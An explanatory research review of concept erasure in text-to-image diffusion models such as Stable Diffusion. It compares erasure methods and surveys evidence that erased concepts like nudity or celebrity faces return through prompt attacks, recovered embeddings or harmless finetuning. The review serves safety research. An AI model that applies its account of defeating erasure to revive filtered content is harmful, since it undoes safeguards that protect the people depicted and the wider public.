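# How overlap between harmful and benign concepts helps generative models relearn what was erased

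## What are concept erasure and relearning?

Concept erasure means editing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a copyrighted cartoon character. The edit should leave everything else the model can generate unchanged. Researchers also use the broader term "machine unlearning", which includes work on language models and the removal of single training examples. Relearning is the return of an erased concept after further training of the model's weights. Training on a few explicit pictures may be enough to bring nudity back, and in some experiments erased concepts returned after training on pictures that did not show them.

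Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. The first release came with a filter that censors explicit output, but users who have the code can switch it off. Retraining on filtered data takes a lot of compute and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Editing the weights takes much less compute, and users can't undo the edit by deleting a line of code, though they may be able to undo it with further training.

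### How a prompt becomes a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (embeddings), a network called the U-Net removes noise from a compressed form of the image (the latent), and a decoder turns the denoised latent into pixels.

Training runs the process backwards. The trainer takes the latent $x$ of an image with its caption $c$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a timestep $t$, and mixes them into $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so later timesteps contain more noise. The U-Net receives $x_t$ and $c$ and must predict $\epsilon$. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

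$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal{D},\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

which is the average squared error of the noise prediction. Finetuning typically minimises the same loss on a different $\mathcal{D}$, and that includes the finetuning that brings an erased concept back.

During training some captions give way to an empty prompt, $\emptyset$, so the model also learns to predict noise without any text. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

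$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset)+\alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset)], \quad \alpha>1$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and one of the main erasure methods reverses that direction.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. For each text embedding $c$, these layers compute a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$, and for each region of the image they compute a query $q$. The match between query and key determines how much of the value flows into that region. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ thus turn text into visual content, and many erasure methods edit only these matrices. But other layers also contribute to how a concept is drawn. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. They found that cross-attention contributed to the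 car when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed with or without the word.

### What should go and what should stay

Erasure starts from two sets of examples. The forget set shows the target concept, which is the one to remove, and the retain set shows the behaviour the model should keep. Many methods fit the general form that Gao and colleagues give, which is to minimise a forgetting loss on the forget set plus $\lambda$ times a retention loss on the retain set, where $\lambda$ sets the trade-off.

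In principle, the two sets divide the training data between them, but in practice nobody sorts billions of images. Some methods need only a prompt that names the target, and the model itself generates the noisy latents for training. One task in *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) used lists of names, with 100 celebrities to erase and others to keep. The hard cases for any such division are the target's neighbours, which are benign concepts that share features with it, such as "donkey" when the target is "horse".

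### Methods of erasure

**Finetuning away from the concept.** Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains a copy of the U-Net while the original, with weights $\theta^*$, stays frozen as a teacher. For a target $c$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\emptyset)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\emptyset)]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

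The inner expression is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. When the prompt names the target, the new model learns to predict noise that leads away from it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this effect. The original method trained for 1,000 steps, with one image per step. The loss has no term for preserving other concepts, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting a single concept without regard to those near it.

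What an erasure method removes depends a good deal on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removed Van Gogh's style mainly where the prompt named him. ESD-u trains the other layers, and it also removed aspects of his style from the work of other artists. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommended ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without any mention in the prompt. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found instead that ESD-x worked better for nudity, which appeared in 14% of its images and 43% of those from ESD-u. Their prompts all contained the word "body", which may explain the disagreement, since ESD-x depends on the prompt's wording.

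Kim and colleagues proposed safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD), which trains the prediction for the target concept to match the model's prediction for the empty prompt, instead of pushing that prediction away from the target. A slowly moving average of the weights limits the damage to everything else.

**Closed-form editing.** Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, pair each target $c_i$ with an anchor concept $a_i$, to which the edit redirects it. The anchor for an artist's name might be "art", and for "nudity" it is the empty prompt. A separate list holds the concepts $p_j$ to preserve. A new matrix $W$ then replaces each old key or value matrix $W_0$, where $W$ solves

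$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i}\|W c_i - W_0\, a_i\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j}\|(W - W_0)\,p_j\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a single matrix formula gives the exact answer in less than a minute. The method also works for many targets, but erasing too many makes images match their prompts less well. The CLIP score, which measures this match, was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 with 100 artists erased, and 21.1 with 500 erased.

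UCE changes the keys and values that a word produces, but the model can still generate the content the word used to produce. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They solved for an embedding $c'$ that produces nearly the same keys and values in the edited matrices as "nudity" did in the original ones. Given $c'$, the edited model generated nude images again. Their method, RECE, alternates between finding such embeddings and erasing them, with a penalty that keeps the embeddings small to limit the effect on other concepts. On the same set of test prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

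**Hybrids.** Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, noticed that attention in the text encoder spreads a concept over the whole prompt. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, they still got a puppy. MACE therefore first makes a closed-form edit so that the surrounding words' keys and values become those of a prompt about something generic. It then trains a small add-on for each target, which suppresses attention to the target's own words in the regions where the object appears. Another closed-form step merges all the add-ons into one set of weights. Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which calls the design a hybrid, notes that the training takes a lot of computation and does not carry over to autoregressive image models, which have no denoising schedule.

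The add-ons are LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation. Full finetuning adjusts every weight in a network. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BD$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $D$ is short and wide, so the adapted matrix is $W+BD$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Anyone who finetunes a model after erasure can likewise use either method.

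Other methods aim to withstand hostile prompts. AdvUnlearn, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, searches for prompts that defeat the current edit and trains against them. It also adds a retention term to the ESD loss and edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO, another of these methods, reduces image quality but withstands an adversarial-token attack that succeeds against RACE, which is also designed to be robust.

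These methods date mostly from 2023 and 2024 and are still common baselines, but their settings vary, so a result for ESD applies to the particular configuration tested. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD, UCE and RECE, among others, but runs ESD-x for 200 iterations at ten times the original learning rate. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching models, which are newer image generators that predict a velocity from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself.

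### Relearning and the claim about related concepts

An erased concept can reappear in two ways. In a prompt attack, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a text or an embedding $c'$ that makes the erased model predict what the original model predicted for the target concept. An attack that invents a new word embedding is also a prompt attack, because it does not change the network. Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt attack succeeded 73% of the time against a model from which ESD had erased nudity.

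Relearning changes the network's weights through finetuning. Each step of plain gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\tau\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})$, where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ is the finetuning data and $\tau$ is the step size. A model that resists prompts for an erased concept can still relearn it this way. RECE specifically targets the embeddings that evade UCE, but Gao and colleagues found that a model erased with RECE also regained nudity when finetuned. The rest of this report covers only relearning.

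Gao and colleagues say relearning is easy partly because erasure leaves related concepts intact, though there may be other causes. A model that has lost "nudity" still has "skin", and this related concept helps it relearn the erased one, presumably because finetuning then has less to rebuild. This idea motivates their defence, meta-unlearning, which makes related concepts fail under harmful finetuning. Their main experiments test the defence more than the idea.

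The claim runs together two questions that call for different evidence.

- **Do neighbours speed up harmful finetuning?** Harmful finetuning is further training on data that shows the target. Gao and colleagues, for example, used images that another generator had made from explicit prompts. Given enough such images almost any capable model would learn the concept, whether or not it had ever known it, so the mere return of the target proves little. What counts is speed: how many steps the return takes when the neighbours are intact, and how many when they are missing or share less with the target.
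- **Can benign finetuning on neighbours revive the target by itself?** Benign finetuning uses data without the target, so whatever comes back must draw heavily on what the weights still hold. Suriyakumar and colleagues call such a return "concept resurgence". In one of their examples MACE erased Jennifer Aniston, and finetuning on randomly selected celebrities made her portrait available again. They describe such data as "seemingly unrelated", but other celebrities are neighbours of a sort, since they too are famous faces with names attached. To show that the relatedness matters, an experiment has to set finetuning on neighbours against finetuning on images that have nothing to do with the target.

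## Why does erasing a concept leave related concepts in the model?

Most erasure methods are designed to preserve related concepts. A text-to image model should still draw skin, women and people in general after nudity is erased, because an image generator that can't draw people is of little use. Related concepts also survive because many harmful concepts consist of harmless parts, and because many methods change little beyond the model's response to a word. Traces of the erased concept may survive too, and they are hard to tell apart from the related concepts when auditing the model.

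### Preserving neighbours on purpose

In Gao and colleagues' general objective, the retention term $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$ protects related concepts. If the forget set holds the nude images, the retain set includes every clothed woman, every face and every hand, and an edit that spoils those pictures raises this term. A model can't do well on this objective unless it can still generate "skin", "woman" and "person".

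In practice, methods replace the full retain set with a few stand-ins. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give a common form of the loss. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights, $c$ for the target, $a$ for the anchor and $n$ for a neutral concept, and leaving out the noisy latent that all the predictions share, it is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|_2^2+\|\epsilon_\theta(n)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(n)\|_2^2$$

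The first term trains the model to respond to the target's name as the original model responds to the anchor. The second keeps the response to the neutral concept unchanged. UCE does the same with a list of concepts to preserve. Gao and colleagues' version also penalizes any change to the attention matrix $W$ from its original value $W^*$, using the term $\lambda_2\|W-W^*\|_2^2$, which partly protects concepts that are not on the list.

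When Bui and colleagues raised the weight on the retain term from 0.01 to 2 in their method, preservation improved steadily and erasure got worse, as expected.

But related concepts can survive without any retain term. The ESD loss has none, and Bui and colleagues used ESD to erase 25 ImageNet classes at once, including five dog breeds. They then generated images of chihuahuas, Tibetan mastiffs, red foxes, white wolves and hyenas. An image classifier had the right class among its top five guesses 94.4% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Presumably this is because finetuning starts from a model that can already generate these animals and changes its weights only as far as the loss requires. For instruments similar to the erased ones, accuracy was only 33.4%, compared with 98.8% for the original model. Strong erasure can thus badly damage related concepts, and *You Can't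 Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that some damage is unavoidable and grows with the overlap between concepts.

### Harmful concepts made of harmless parts

Nudity involves skin, a body and the absence of clothes. A copyrighted character may be little more than a particular arrangement of colours and shapes, each of which appears in many other images. A model can stop producing such a combination and still keep the parts, because it only has to stop putting them together in response to certain prompts. Losing the ability to draw skin as well would not lower the forgetting loss any further.

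Erasing nudity can remove some parts of the concept more than others. After Bui and colleagues erased it with their own method, a detector found fewer exposed breasts and genitals than after ESD or UCE, but more feet. During training, their method searches for an anchor concept and preserves the model's response to it. Here the search moved through concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which correlated strongly with feet and less with the more sensitive body parts. Preserving the model's response to these anchors therefore preserved feet too.

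The mixture of harmful and harmless features also limits methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe latent diffusion (SLD) steers each denoising step away from a description of unsafe content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this steering signal as highly composite. Steering strong enough to remove the unsafe content also suppresses benign features.

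The parts of an erased concept do not always survive, however. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives examples in which every method left the model unable to draw a green handbag after erasing "green broccoli". The edit may have damaged "green", which the two phrases share. But the models also lost the ability to draw a red clock after "large bed" was erased, and those phrases have no obvious part in common. So some of the damage probably comes from imprecise editing rather than shared features.

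### Breaking the link between word and image

Many methods train only on prompts that name the target. The easiest way to meet that training objective may be to change what the name retrieves and leave the model's ability to draw the target largely intact. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) interprets concept erasure as disrupting text-image alignment. Its method makes small changes to the text encoder by gradient ascent, stepping in the direction that increases a loss, so that the target's name maps to some nearby concept in the encoder's space. Since the method edits the text encoder, the U-Net keeps whatever ability it had to draw the target.

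UCE and ESD-x edit the U-Net, but only in the cross-attention layers, where the text comes in. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested UCE and ESD and found that erased objects came back with high visual fidelity after light finetuning. It concludes that these edits often change only surface behaviour and leave deeper generative representations intact. This is plausible, but we would also expect fast relearning if the target were gone and related concepts made it easy to rebuild.

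*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes guidance-based avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from destruction-based removal, in which it loses the ability to draw it. SLD is the clearest case of avoidance because it does not change the model's weights. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measured how often nudity still appeared in 1,500 images from each of several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With SLD, the rate was 14.1% on prompts like those its developers tuned it for and 85.5% on explicit prompts. With RECE, it was 1.4% on both sets. With ESD, it was 1.9% on one set and 9.8% on the other, which the paper counts as stable, although the relative change is almost as large as for SLD.

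A low rate on such a test shows only that prompts rarely produce the target, so researchers have built audits to find out what the weights still contain.

### What audits find inside erased models

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, started from pictures rather than prompts. It used inversion, which runs image generation backwards to estimate the starting noise that would have produced a given image. The audit covered nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench), though it did not test every method on every concept. For each picture of the target concept, it examined how closely the erased model could reproduce the picture and whether the model might plausibly draw the required starting noise at random.

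The reproductions were close, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of how well the pixels match) of about 25 decibels or higher. To judge the starting noise, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far its likelihood was from that of truly random noise, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that images of the erased concept are no less likely than ordinary photographs, and successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many of the erased models scored about the same as the unedited one. The researchers also found several different noise patterns that led to the same picture. In their view, some of the methods had erased a concept "via a text proxy" without forgetting it.

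A serious objection to this reading, raised partly in the paper's own limitations section, is that inversion may work because a diffusion model can reproduce a wide range of images, including ones unlike its training data. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and had a model with "church" erased reconstruct the result. When they put the patches of the reconstruction back in order, its similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original picture's, although a classifier no longer recognised it. No one would say that the model had a memory of the scrambled picture. The scrambled picture did come out worse, at 15 decibels and with less likely starting noise, so the measure is somewhat informative. But a model that had never seen a church would have been a better control than the unedited model used for comparison, which had learned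 all six concepts.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to intervene inside the network. These small auxiliary networks re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers trained them only on the original model, so that the dictionary would not reflect the erasure, and then used them to examine activations in both the original and the erased model.

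The audit went through four steps for each pair of a concept and an erasure method:

1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other.
2. Find the features that distinguish the two prompts in the original model but do so much less in the erased one. The main setting used 30 of these.
3. Add the original model's values for these features to the erased model's activations while it generates images of new scenes. The weights and the prompts stay the same.
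4. Compare the results with a control that puts the same values on randomly chosen features. The concept counts as recovered if a detector finds it in at least 20 percentage points more images than in the control, and a statistical test on the detector's scores agrees.

Shi and colleagues planned to test this intervention on 13 concepts with each of six erasure methods. Of the 78 concept-method pairs, 67 had enough usable images, and the intervention recovered the erased concept in 40.

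| Type of concept | Pairs tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

For nudity, the detector found the target in 48% to 77% of images, depending on the erasure method, and in at most 6% of the control images. The probe failed to recover an erased object in only two cases, both with ESD-u, which does not edit cross-attention. For the five methods that edited only cross-attention, the probe recovered the concept in all 23 pairs of a method with an object or nudity. This fits the view that such edits cut the concept's link to the text but leave much of the model's ability to draw it, though ESD-u was tested in only five pairs and the probe recovered the concept in three of them.

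There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The 40 recoveries combine the results of two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 pairs on their own. Shi and colleagues also made some design decisions after seeing test results, and they call the main experiment exploratory. They tried again to recover cats from a model edited with UCE, this time using new scenes and a probe fixed in advance. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images and in none of the 48 controls, which falls short of the original 20-point margin. In a separate sample, human raters judged that 10 of 20 images showed a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

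When sparse features fail to recover an erased concept, the concept may still be in the model. They recovered nothing for Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but simply adding the average difference between the original model's activations for the two kinds of prompt met the recovery margin in 9 of 14 pairs. The resulting images had the artist's brushwork but not the composition.

A more basic problem is that the added values come from the original model. When Shi and colleagues applied an early version of the cat intervention to 40 prompts for dogs, cats appeared in 29 of the images, so the intervention itself carries information about cats. Its success shows that the erased model can still turn an internal description of a cat into a picture, but not that it still stores that description. Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how much target information remains after erasure.

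Some of the unsuccessful images are relevant to the idea that harmful concepts consist of harmless parts. One was filled with cat fur, with no cat. Another showed Spider-Man's gloved hand on a grey suit, and a third showed Pikachu's ears, eyes and cheek marks on the white animal that the erased model drew instead of Pikachu. The erased models could evidently still render these parts without assembling the whole. But the probe adds the same direction everywhere in the image, which may itself favour textures and fragments over layout.

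### The choice of anchor

How well neighbours survive also depends on where an erasure method sends the target. Bui and colleagues tested this with 25 ImageNet classes in five groups of related concepts: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They measured the damage that erasing $c$ does to another concept $c_j$ as

$$\Delta(c,c_j)=G_0(c_j)-G_c(c_j)$$

where $G_0$ and $G_c$ are the shares of 500 images in which a classifier recognised $c_j$ before and after the erasure. With the empty prompt as anchor, most of the damage was local. Erasing "English springer" hurt the other dogs badly and left most of the vehicles and instruments alone. Two unrelated concepts did suffer, "oboe" and "bell cote", but the original model already drew those poorly.

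They then erased one concept from each group with seven different anchors.

| Anchor | Effect on neighbours | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Least change | Weakest erasure |
| Two close relatives that are not synonyms | Best preservation among anchors that worked | Effective erasure |
| The general category, such as "dog" | Related concepts still lost quality | Slightly weaker erasure |
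| Two unrelated concepts | About the same as the empty prompt | Effective erasure |
| The empty prompt | Clear local damage | Effective erasure |

The close relative worked best as the anchor in all five groups, for example when "English springer" was redirected to "Clumber spaniel" and "garbage truck" to "moving van". Bui and colleagues suggest that a nearby anchor requires a smaller change to the weights. A springer and a Clumber spaniel share fur, ears, legs and a typical setting, so the edit only has to change what distinguishes them. If the anchor is the empty prompt, the edit has to suppress everything the model associates with "springer", including features it uses to generate other dogs. When the retain term also preserves the anchor, choosing a close relative also protects the model where the edit would do the most damage.

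This doesn't fully explain why the general category did poorly. Bui and colleagues had expected "dog" to do less damage as an anchor than the empty prompt, but it still harmed the model's ability to generate the related breeds.

An anchor can also be too close to the target for erasure to work well. Adaptive Guided Erasure searches for an anchor that differs from the target but is sensitive to the edit. In one test, the candidates came from ChatGPT and closely resembled each target, such as "chapel" and "shrine" for "church". The model retained the concepts it was meant to keep, and the classifier's top five included the right class for 96.5% of those images. But the erased class was missing from the top five in only 42% of images, compared with 93% when the candidates were ImageNet classes.

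If intact neighbouring concepts make relearning easier, the anchors that best preserve them could also make an erasure easier to undo. The anchor experiment did not test this, because it measured only preservation and erasure.

### Neighbours and residue

The neighbours of an erased concept are benign abilities that the model is supposed to have, such as drawing skin. Residue is information about the erased concept itself that the edit failed to remove, such as a stored pattern for nude bodies that the word "nude" no longer activates. A model may retain both, and either could make relearning fast, because finetuning can build on the neighbours or may only have to reconnect the word to the stored pattern.

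Gao and colleagues attribute relearning to related concepts that remain in the model, but most of the evidence from audits can't separate their effect from that of leftover traces of the erased concept. A model might reconstruct a picture of a church because it retains the concept of a church, or because it can draw walls, windows and sky. It might respond to an added cat direction because it still represents cats, or because it can draw fur and whiskers and the direction specifies how to combine them. Rapid recovery under finetuning on pictures of the target is also ambiguous, since those pictures supply whatever the related concepts lack.

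Suriyakumar and colleagues reported that finetuning an erased model on other celebrities made it able to generate Jennifer Aniston again. General knowledge of faces could not have supplied her particular features, so some residue of her must have remained in the model. Nudity is harder to judge, because a model may be able to recover much of it from skin and bodies alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare an erased model with one that had never trained on the target but knew all the related concepts. If both learned the target equally quickly, the related concepts would be enough to explain the speed. If the erased model learned it clearly faster, that would point to residue.

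## How much of an erased concept returns after harmless finetuning?

How much of an erased concept returns ranges from almost nothing to almost everything and depends heavily on the erasure method. Most of the evidence comes from Suriyakumar and colleagues (2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), whose result for Jennifer Aniston was part of a much larger set of tests. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) also reports that erased concepts can return after finetuning on unrelated data.

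### Set-up of the tests

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn. EraseDiff and Scissorhands grew out of work on removing the influence of particular training data. SalUn updates only the weights most relevant to the target concept. The researchers repeated most of the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE.

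In each of four tasks, they erased the target concept and measured how often the model still produced it. They then finetuned the model on randomly chosen concepts from the same domain, excluding the target, and measured again. Finetuning ran for 1,000 steps and usually trained a LoRA, though for UCE it trained all the weights. The setup was meant to imitate a developer adding ordinary material to a model that someone else has made safe.

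| Task | What they erased | What they finetuned on | What counted as a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 100 people | 250 images of 10 other celebrities | A face classifier identifies the person in the prompt |
| Objects | Automobiles, ships and birds | 40 images of 8 other things, such as trout, roses and oak trees | CLIP matches the image to the erased object |
| Characters | Iron Man | Images of nine other characters, such as Gandalf and Daffy Duck | A vision-language model recognises Iron Man |
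| Unsafe content | Hate, harassment, violence and self-harm | Images from prompts that had never produced a flagged picture | A classifier flags the image as inappropriate |

The four detectors differ in strictness. The face classifier, the Giphy Celebrity Detector, correctly names more than 99% of the celebrities that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws, so a score near 100% means a full return. For Iron Man, the researchers asked the vision-language model Molmo whether he was in the image and who was in it, and counted either a "yes" or the right name, which makes false positives more likely. Q16, the classifier for unsafe content, judges only whether an image is inappropriate, not whether it shows the kind of content that the prompt is meant to elicit.

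### Celebrities and objects

The table gives the share of images in which the detector found an erased celebrity or object, for five of the seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Task | Method | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| Celebrities | SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| Celebrities | MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| Celebrities | UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
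| Objects | EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Objects | ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| Objects | SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| Objects | MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Objects | UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

After ESD, finetuning on pictures of ten people almost completely undid the erasure of a hundred others. As with Jennifer Aniston, information about nearly all of those faces must have stayed in the weights. The same reasoning applies to EraseDiff and the objects, because 40 pictures of things like fish and flowers contain very little information about ships. If neighbours help in these cases, they probably do so by making information still in the weights accessible to finetuning.

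Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return of erased concepts in all four tasks with MACE, but for objects the share of images with the target fell slightly. With UCE, the increases were too small to matter.

Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar for celebrities. Harmless finetuning raised the share that the classifier recognised from 29.1% to 92.9% after erasure with ESD, and from 0.2% to 0.4% after erasure with UCE.

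### Iron Man and unsafe content

Iron Man returned much less often than the celebrities. After finetuning, he appeared in 10% of images from models edited with ESD or SDD, compared with none before, and he never appeared with UCE. With MACE, the rate rose from 10% to 27%, but the test used only five prompts and the reported margins were 10 and 17 percentage points, so this increase may be due to chance. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was edited with ESD, he did not return after finetuning.

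The unsafe-content results are harder to interpret, because some of the erasures had largely failed before finetuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this task with prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least seven images out of ten, so an unedited model should score about 70% or more. After UCE the score was still 64.9%, and finetuning raised it to 67.0%. This small rise is little evidence that UCE resists relearning, because UCE had barely removed the content in the first place. ESD's score rose from 54.7% to 84.0%, which is also hard to interpret. Its result is much clearer on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the score rose from 15.5% after erasure to 78.0% after finetuning.

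SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate any images. With celebrities, it erased too little. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier still recognised 80.4% of the erased celebrities before finetuning, so the 93.4% score after finetuning mostly reflects faces the model could already generate.

None of the four tasks covers nudity, one of the most common targets of erasure. Gao and colleagues measured how much of it returned in tests of their defence.

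### How unrelated was the finetuning data?

Suriyakumar and colleagues call their finetuning images unrelated to the erased concepts, but in their main experiments the two came from the same domain. Other celebrities are related to the erased ones, and Gandalf and Iron Man are arguably related too, since both are fictional characters with a recognisable costume.

The erased objects were less closely related to the finetuning set, which consisted mostly of animals and plants. Two of the three objects were vehicles. A trout has little in common with an automobile, though it may have something in common with a bird. Finetuning on this set still brought the erased objects back almost completely after ESD and EraseDiff. This is evidence against the idea that a concept returns strongly only when the finetuning images closely resemble it.

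The finetuning data and the tests also shared prompt wording. One of the prompts used to make the finetuning images of celebrities was "A portrait of" followed by a name, and the researchers tested for the erased celebrities with the same wording. The object task used "a photo of the" in both finetuning and testing, and the character task used the same five templates in both. If these prompts also served as captions, finetuning may have repaired the model's response to the shared words. This could matter especially for MACE, which edits the keys and values of the words around the target's name. Shared wording might then bring back a concept even if the images had nothing in common.

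The finetuning images were also synthetic. If they came from the unedited Stable Diffusion, training on them may have pulled the weights back towards the original model regardless of what the images showed. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the erased concept's return with a linear model in which the finetuning data overlaps with that concept. Their main experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the domain, the wording and the source of the images didn't vary.

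### What affects the size of the return

A little finetuning is enough to bring back some of an erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE, then varied the number of finetuning steps and images. The classifier recognised the erased person in 12% of portraits after only 20 steps on the 250 images, and in 16% after the full 1,000 steps on 50 images. The rate rose with more steps and with more images.

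It also made little difference whether finetuning trained a LoRA or all the weights. Full finetuning sometimes brought back more of the erased concept, but the researchers concluded that the original erasure mattered more than the finetuning method.

The researchers erased 1, 5, 10 or 100 celebrities and, separately, 1, 3 or 5 objects. The return grew sharply with the number of erased concepts only with ESD. This may partly explain why the celebrities returned after ESD while Iron Man hardly did, since he was erased alone and they were erased as a group of 100. The researchers could not check this by erasing more characters, because erasing more than one badly damaged the characters they wanted to keep.

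The choice of anchor mattered for MACE. With ten celebrities erased, the researchers tried three anchors:

- "an object"
- "a person", which is the usual choice
- "a female celebrity" or "a male celebrity", depending on the target

The most specific anchor led to the largest return. For ships, the anchor "ground" led to a smaller return than "object". These results suggest that an anchor close to the target makes the erasure easier to undo. Bui and colleagues found that redirecting a target to a close relative also protects its neighbours best. But "a female celebrity" is a general category, and they found that categories protect neighbours less well than close relatives do, so the anchors that protect neighbours best may not be the ones that make erasure easiest to undo.

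Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that a nearby anchor requires only a small change to the weights, which later training can easily reverse. To test this, they varied a penalty in MACE that keeps the edited weights close to the original ones. When the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.001, the classifier recognised more than half of the images of the erased celebrities after finetuning. The penalty had no effect for ships. The researchers attribute this to the anchor "ground", which is so far from "ship" that the edit has to be large anyway.

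These findings also fit the idea that an erased concept returns more easily when related concepts are intact. A close anchor and a strong penalty both preserve more of the original model, including those related concepts. Telling the two explanations apart would require edits of equal size that damage the related concepts by different amounts.

Finetuning also occasionally brought back an erased object when the prompt didn't name it. After MACE had erased automobiles, a finetuned model drew one in response to "A photo of an airplane". Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such images using about 2,000 prompts that named objects the model was meant to keep, and counted only those in which the erased object had not appeared before finetuning. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images, after SDD had erased five objects. They found none with EraseDiff, Scissorhands or SalUn, even though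 finetuning restored nearly all of EraseDiff's erased objects when the prompt named them.

### Why does UCE resist?

UCE's resistance may come from editing only the cross-attention layers. Some ESD results support this, since the concept returned less often when ESD trained those layers. But it returned even less when ESD trained all the layers, so limiting the edit to cross-attention can't be what protects a model in general.

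Finetuning only the cross-attention layers, which UCE had changed, did not bring back the erased celebrities, so their absence can't be explained by finetuning having missed those layers. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared this with finetuning the whole model. With 100 celebrities erased, the classifier recognised 0.1% of the portraits before finetuning, 0.1% after finetuning cross-attention and 0.3% after finetuning the whole model.

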